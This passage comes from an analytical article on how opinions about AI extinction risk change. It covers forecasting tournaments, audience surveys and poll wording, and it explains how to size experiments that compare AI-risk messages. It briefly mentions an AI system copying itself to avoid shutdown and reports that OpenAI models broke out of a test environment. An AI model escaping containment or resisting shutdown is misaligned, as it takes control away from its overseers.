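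Attendees picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. (The median rose by 20 points, but only because it moved from one range to the next. Six people in ten did not change their answer.)

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
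|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 6-point rise came from the arguments. The survey was anonymous, but some attendees may still have felt they were expected to give a higher number after an hour with the author. The audience also started far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Both people who analysed the audience survey had been on stage, and one had argued for the conclusion that the audience moved towards. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an independent analysis would have been more convincing.

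The average rise of 6 points also excludes 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey, because they could not be matched to a second one. If none of those 40 changed their estimate, the average rise across all 129 would be about 4 points.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could account for some of the pattern across the rows. Someone who had just been surprised by an argument might well have decided that they had known little about the subject, while someone who heard nothing new would have felt well informed. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated the counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

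### Months of argument among forecasters

Perhaps an hour is too short. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exercise, a tournament on threats to humanity that brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on questions about the next year or two. They wrote forecasts, explained them and argued about them online, and could win money for persuading others.

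The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially on questions that will be settled too late for them to be embarrassed by a wrong answer.

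Some participants give a more mundane explanation in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They recall hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teammates known only by anonymous usernames. One had forgotten the details of a forecast by the time anyone responded. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament may therefore have shown the effect of slow comment threads more than the effect of good arguments.

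The institute's next project dealt with most of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and the concerned participants 31. They read background material, questioned outside experts, and had regular one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view, which they could do well by the end. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

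| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 points to 19.9, or by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Percentage points flatter this result, though, because the two groups disagreed by a factor of hundreds. In odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), the concerned group began

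$$\frac{0.25/0.75}{0.001/0.999} \approx 333$$

times higher than the sceptics and ended about 208 times higher. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, the gap closed by only 8%. The sceptics' mean even fell slightly while their median rose, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side at all.

Most of this small movement was not due to argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them explained that, after the release of GPT-4 that March, governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The study had no control group that forecast twice without debating in between, but the participants' explanations suggest that such a group would have moved too.

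The debate also shows why the 51% from Gates's interviews is hard to interpret. Of the 22 participants, 15 changed their estimate for some reason other than correcting a typing error, so a follow-up survey could have reported that two-thirds had updated their views, even though the groups hardly converged. Academics in other fields give similarly ambiguous answers. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

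The sceptics were hard to persuade. Rosenberg and colleagues had picked them from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, so most had already heard months of argument. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a machine-learning engineer who has never thought about the subject would respond, but it is evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they understood the case. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species reached their continent.

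Campaigners may not need to close this gap. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%, counting huge losses of population or well-being as well as extinction. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." People whose estimates of extinction risk this century differ by a factor of hundreds might still support the same safety rules, so a campaign could test its effect better by asking about those rules than by asking for another probability.

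### What AI progress has changed

Events since 2022 have given both sides plenty of reason to reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of happening by then.

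Participants who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run than those who did badly, so the results don't show that the more worried side was right. However, the comparison covers 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, so it isn't a clean test of whether the people who understood AI best were the most worried.

Researchers have to survey the same people more than once to see whether they respond to events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions from 264 experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, who answered first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity;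 and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 levels to 0.17. They converged more on this question after nine months of news than similar groups had on extinction after months of organised argument. The comparison is loose because people can expect AI to matter without fearing it. In the same survey, 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

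Participants also disagreed a lot about what the same nine months of news meant, which the average doesn't show. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, but 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

Forecasters who follow AI full time have reversed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive. In 2023 and 2024, these forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier. In 2025, nearly all of those who changed their forecasts moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group then moved its forecast only slightly earlier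 in its next update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). AI researchers who are alarmed by one year's progress may be reassured by the next year's, so a campaign can't rely on events to keep pushing opinion in one direction.

The wider panel expects AGI much later. In spring 2026 its median expert forecast AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century, by a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every desk job. These experts may still be adjusting their forecasts too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. Other forecasters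 have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were mostly close, although they were 20 percentage points too low on one test of hacking ability.

It is harder to say whether all this has made experts more afraid of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is rapid until 2030, and 2% if it is slow. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. The institute asked different people and attached different conditions, so the lower figures are not evidence that experts have become less worried.

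The newer forecasts do suggest how events could change risk estimates without any new argument about danger. Suppose an expert considers only those two scenarios and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. Their overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If a year of impressive models leads them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the estimate becomes 6%, even though they have learned nothing about whether AI will obey people.

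The sceptics in the 2023 debate were unimpressed by theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, much as legislators followed their officemates. But they did not expect to move very far. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a highly informative event, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and thinks the event is 20% likely. The estimate would rise to 3.4% if the event happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. OpenAI's models have since broken out of a test environment, which is close to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

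## How to design a test that compares AI risk messages

Nobody appears to have compared op-ed-length warnings about extinction, loss of control, misuse and jobs on the same outcome. Such a study would need five groups, one for each danger and one that reads a neutral article about AI. The 2018 op-ed experiment is a good starting point, but it used only one text per topic, each by a different author, and no opposing message.

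### Ten texts for each danger

If each danger had only one op-ed and the jobs op-ed won, its author might just have been the best writer of the four. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, tested 336 short arguments of 14 kinds, for and against 12 British policies. Appeals to expert authority were among the most persuasive kinds on average, and personal attacks among the least. But persuasiveness varied far more within kinds than between them, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments of all. The subjects ranged from fracking to tuition fees, so ten op-eds on extinction would probably vary less than that, but one op-ed would still not reliably represent the whole frame.

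Researchers disagree about how many texts a test needs. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten can be plenty if researchers choose them carefully and check the result for each one. He reanalysed an experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when it was deliberate. Across 20 pairs of stories, they did on average, but only 11 pairs showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, and participants may have favoured revealing his secret to get him help. The average effect of ten op-eds on jobs could likewise depend on one that happens to mention the reader's children.

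Ten texts per danger is a reasonable compromise. Ten writers could each write four 700-word op-eds, one on each danger, so that a gifted writer helps all four frames equally. All 40 would carry the same byline and end with the same recommendation. If a real expert agreed with all 40 and was willing to sign them, the researchers wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

Texts matched this closely may not resemble anything people normally read, but texts sampled from real life differ in many ways at once (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026, *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*). For example, social media posts with profanity may also be about different topics from posts without it. Ben-Michael and Branson propose generating a large pool of texts with AI, or drawing on a database, and then sampling from it in a way that balances the two problems. They have illustrated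 the method only on hypothetical experiments.

Matched texts are better for a campaigner choosing which danger to write about, because the campaigner controls the length, byline and recommendation anyway. Someone who wants to know how published op-eds affect their readers should sample published op-eds, though those on extinction may differ from those on jobs in more than their subject.

### One main question, chosen in advance

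The main question should suit all four messages equally well. In earlier experiments, messages changed policy views most when the policy was an obvious answer to the problem they described, so a question about retraining workers would favour the jobs op-eds, and one about an "off switch" would favour the loss-of-control op-eds. It would be fairer to ask about the recommendation that all 40 op-eds share, such as a federal agency that tests powerful AI systems and can block their release. Participants would rate their support from 1 to 7. The researchers could also ask about belief in each danger and AI's importance relative to other issues, and offer participants a real petition to sign.

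Researchers should publish the main question, the planned comparisons and the rules for excluding people before anyone takes part, and decide how to treat people who don't answer. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed an archive of campaign advertisements. In 2018, people who had watched an unrelated video were more likely to choose "no opinion" than people who had watched a candidate's advertisement, so dropping those answers leaves two groups that are no longer alike. In most surveys, the testing company also kept no record of people who left after being assigned a video. Where its engineers could reconstruct the numbers, about 4% had left. More people may give up on a 700-word article, perhaps especially if they find it absurd.

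### How wording changes the level of support

The wording of a question can change people's answers more than any op-ed does. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 Americans and deliberately asked questions similar to those in other recent polls. The figures are no longer a good guide to public opinion, but the gaps between polls still show how much wording can affect the results.

| Answer | Other poll | Rethink Priorities | Main difference in the question |
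|---|---|---|---|
| Support a pause on some AI research | 58–61% (YouGov, three versions) | 51% | Rethink Priorities said that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed; one YouGov version said more than 1,000 had signed |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 44% (YouGov) | 22% within 50 years, 9% within 10 | YouGov set no time limit |
| AI will do more good than harm | 9% (Monmouth University) | 48% | Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer possible answers |
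| A federal agency should regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs | 55% (Monmouth University) | 70% | Very similar wording |

The opposing view that Rethink Priorities included may not explain the lower support for a pause, because YouGov also included a short statement of opposition in one of its three versions and still found 60% support with it. The two polls in the last row also differed by 15 points despite having nearly the same wording. They took place about three months apart and recruited people differently. Only randomly assigning the wording within one survey could show how much of each gap the wording explains.

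Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement varied widely between groups, even though the wording stayed the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At the Harvard book talk, 93% of attendees agreed before the event and 96% afterwards. A campaign that surveyed such an audience only after a talk and compared the result with the national poll could report a 26-point rise, even though the talk raised agreement by at most 3 points.

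Every group in an experiment answers the same question, so slanted wording raises or lowers support in all the groups and mostly doesn't affect the difference between them. It can still hide a message's effect if nearly everyone in the control group already supports the policy.

### How large a difference to expect

Sample size depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting. Campaign archives are a better guide to that difference than the 2018 op-eds, whose effects were unusually large. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, the average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 in state and congressional races in 2020, and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. After removing chance variation, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was about half the average effect.

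The same ratio gives a rough target for AI op-eds. If the average op-ed moves its readers by 0.1 SD, which is Coppock's rule of thumb, effects would have a spread of about 0.05 SD across op-eds, and two op-eds picked at random would differ by about 0.06 SD on average. If the average effect is 0.2 SD, they would differ by about 0.11 SD. So a study that compares messages should aim to detect differences of 0.05 to 0.10 SD, about half the effect of reading an op-ed compared with not reading one.

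This is only a guess, because the archive's advertisements are for Democratic candidates, and many voters had already made up their minds about them. Opinions on AI may be easier to change, and messages about the four dangers may differ more from each other than two advertisements for the same senator do. The most persuasive message may also change over time, since features that predicted an advertisement's success in the archive in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020.

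### The sample-size formula

Suppose two groups of $n$ people read different messages, and the true difference between their average answers is $d$ SDs. The number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, at which a difference must be at least 1.96 times its standard error to count as significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would fall below the threshold half the time. If the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors larger, the estimate reaches the threshold 80% of the time, which is called 80% power. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

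For a difference of 0.10 SD, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. For 0.05 SD, it gives about 6,270, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample. *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research* reports that 95% of the 214 respondents in one of its studies underestimated the sample needed to detect a small effect.

Rainey (2025), in *Power Rules*, gives a multiplier of 2.5 standard errors, which fits a one-sided test, instead of the two-sided multiplier of 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84). A one-sided test needs about 20% fewer people, but a comparison of four messages should use the two-sided version because any of them might be the most effective.

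The formula assumes that the groups are the same size, that answers vary equally within each group, and that everyone takes in the text. If one person in five absorbs nothing, a difference of 0.10 SD shrinks to 0.08 and the number needed rises to 2,450. The formula's greatest weakness is that nobody knows $d$ before the study. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of researchers who run political experiments, calls choosing such inputs "informed guesswork".

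Four messages make six pairs to compare. Dividing the 5% significance level by six, to allow for the number of tests, raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.64 and the required sample size by more than half. Researchers can avoid some of this increase by naming one comparison in advance, such as extinction against jobs, and treating the others as exploratory.

Researchers can reduce the required sample further by asking the main question both before and after participants read the text. If the two answers have a correlation of $r$, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the required sample by $1 - r^2$, which is about half when $r = 0.7$.

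| Difference to detect between two messages | People per group | With an earlier answer (correlation 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD, one planned comparison | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.10 SD, all six pairs | 2,420 | 1,240 |
| 0.05 SD, one planned comparison | 6,270 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 SD, all six pairs | 9,690 | 4,940 |

Researchers used to avoid asking the same question before and after a message, for fear that people would stick to their first answer or guess the study's purpose. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by running six well-known experiments with and without the first question, using 13,163 Americans. Asking beforehand consistently made the effects slightly smaller, but they still recommend it in most cases because it makes the estimates so much more precise. The reduction matters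 even less when comparing messages, as long as it is about the same for each one.

### Why more readers can't replace more texts

These sample sizes are enough to compare the particular op-eds in the study. A claim about extinction messages in general also has to allow for luck in which op-eds the writers happened to produce. If the true effects of op-eds on the same danger have an SD of $s$, and there are $k$ op-eds per danger, the standard error of the difference between two dangers is

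$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

Adding readers shrinks only the first term. The table takes $s$ = 0.05 SD, the rough figure from the campaign archive.

| Op-eds per danger | Smallest difference reliably detected with 1,570 readers per danger | With unlimited readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With one op-ed per danger, even a study of the whole American population could not reliably detect a general difference of 0.10 SD between extinction and jobs. With ten op-eds per danger, a study could almost do so with 1,570 readers, and would need about 2,580 to do it reliably. Ten op-eds per danger are still too few to detect a difference of 0.05 SD reliably. Using the same writers for all four dangers should help somewhat, because differences in their general skill cancel out. Researchers can pool the 40 texts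 in one statistical model, so they don't need enough readers for each op-ed to produce a significant result.

### A month later, and after a reply

A follow-up survey after 30 days would show which message lasts. If half of each effect has gone by then, as with the 2018 op-eds, a difference of 0.10 SD between two messages has become 0.05 SD. The study then needs 6,270 people per group in the later survey. At the 2018 return rate of 69%, the researchers would have to recruit 6,270 / 0.69, or about 9,090 people per group, and 45,450 in all. (An earlier answer reduces this too, though by less, because answers a month apart are less closely correlated.)

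Practitioners told Hewitt and colleagues that testing an advertisement costs about $2.50 per participant. At that price, five groups of 1,570 would cost about $20,000, and five groups of 9,090 would cost about $114,000, excluding payments for the second survey. Reading an op-ed takes longer than watching an advertisement, so the cost would be higher. A small organisation might reasonably choose the cheaper study and report the follow-up result as a rough estimate.

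Half of each group should also read a reply, and the other half an unrelated article of the same length. Hewitt and colleagues point out that voters interpret a message in light of others they have received, so the warning that persuades best on its own may not do so once someone answers it. The reply needs to be equally relevant to all four warnings. A column calling superintelligence science fiction would weaken the extinction op-eds but not the jobs op-eds, whereas one arguing that a new agency would give China the lead would challenge the recommendation they all share. Everyone should answer the main question for the first time before reading this second article, so that it can't affect the immediate results.

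Testing whether a reply weakens one warning more than another takes a large sample, because it compares two differences, each based on half-sized groups. Detecting a 0.10 SD change in the gap between two warnings takes about 6,270 people per warning, four times 1,570. A smaller study could still show whether the reply weakens the four warnings on average.

### Adding a sample of elites

The same texts and questions could go to legislators, officials, journalists and policy staff. To learn whether a message moves them less than it moves the public, the researchers have to compare four averages: elites who read the message, elites who read the neutral article, and the same two groups among the public. Each average adds uncertainty, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

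$$n = \frac{4 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} = \frac{31.36}{d^2}$$

If elites responded at the 6.7% rate that Coppock and colleagues got, a comparison for just one message would require the following numbers of invitations.

| Gap between elites and the public | People in each of the four groups | Elites needed | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 350 | 700 | 10,400 |
| 0.10 SD | 3,140 | 6,270 | 93,500 |

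The 2018 experiment found an average gap of about 0.30 SD. Almost no one could detect a gap of 0.10 SD, because that would take nearly three times as many addresses as the researchers had. The standard errors in their comparisons were 0.08 to 0.09 SD for each op-ed, so they could reliably detect only gaps of about a quarter of an SD or more.

Testing all four warnings and the neutral article on elites would take five groups of 350 and about 26,000 invitations. With a large public sample of 1,570 people per group, about 200 elites per group are enough to detect a gap of 0.30 SD, which cuts the invitations to roughly 15,000. But AI op-eds probably have smaller effects than the 2018 ones. If a warning moves the public by only 0.1 or 0.2 SD, the gap would be too small to detect even if elites didn't move at all. The elite sample would then be more useful for estimating how far elites move than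 for proving that they differ from the public.

### A checklist for claims that a message "works"

- Did chance decide who saw the message, and did a comparison group answer the same question at the same time? A comparison between two separate polls fails this test.
- What did the comparison group read: nothing, or a neutral text on the same subject?
- What changed: a belief, support for a policy, AI's importance among other issues, or something people did?
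- Did the researchers choose that outcome before they saw the data, and have they published the results for every message and question they tested?
- How many texts represented each danger, and does the result survive without the most successful one?
- Did the researchers test the winner directly against the runner-up? One message can differ significantly from the control group and another not, even when the two are almost equally persuasive.
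- How uncertain is the result? Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. If that is larger than any plausible effect, "no difference" means very little.
- When did participants answer, how many came back later, and had they heard a reply by then?
- Do the participants resemble the people the campaign wants to persuade?
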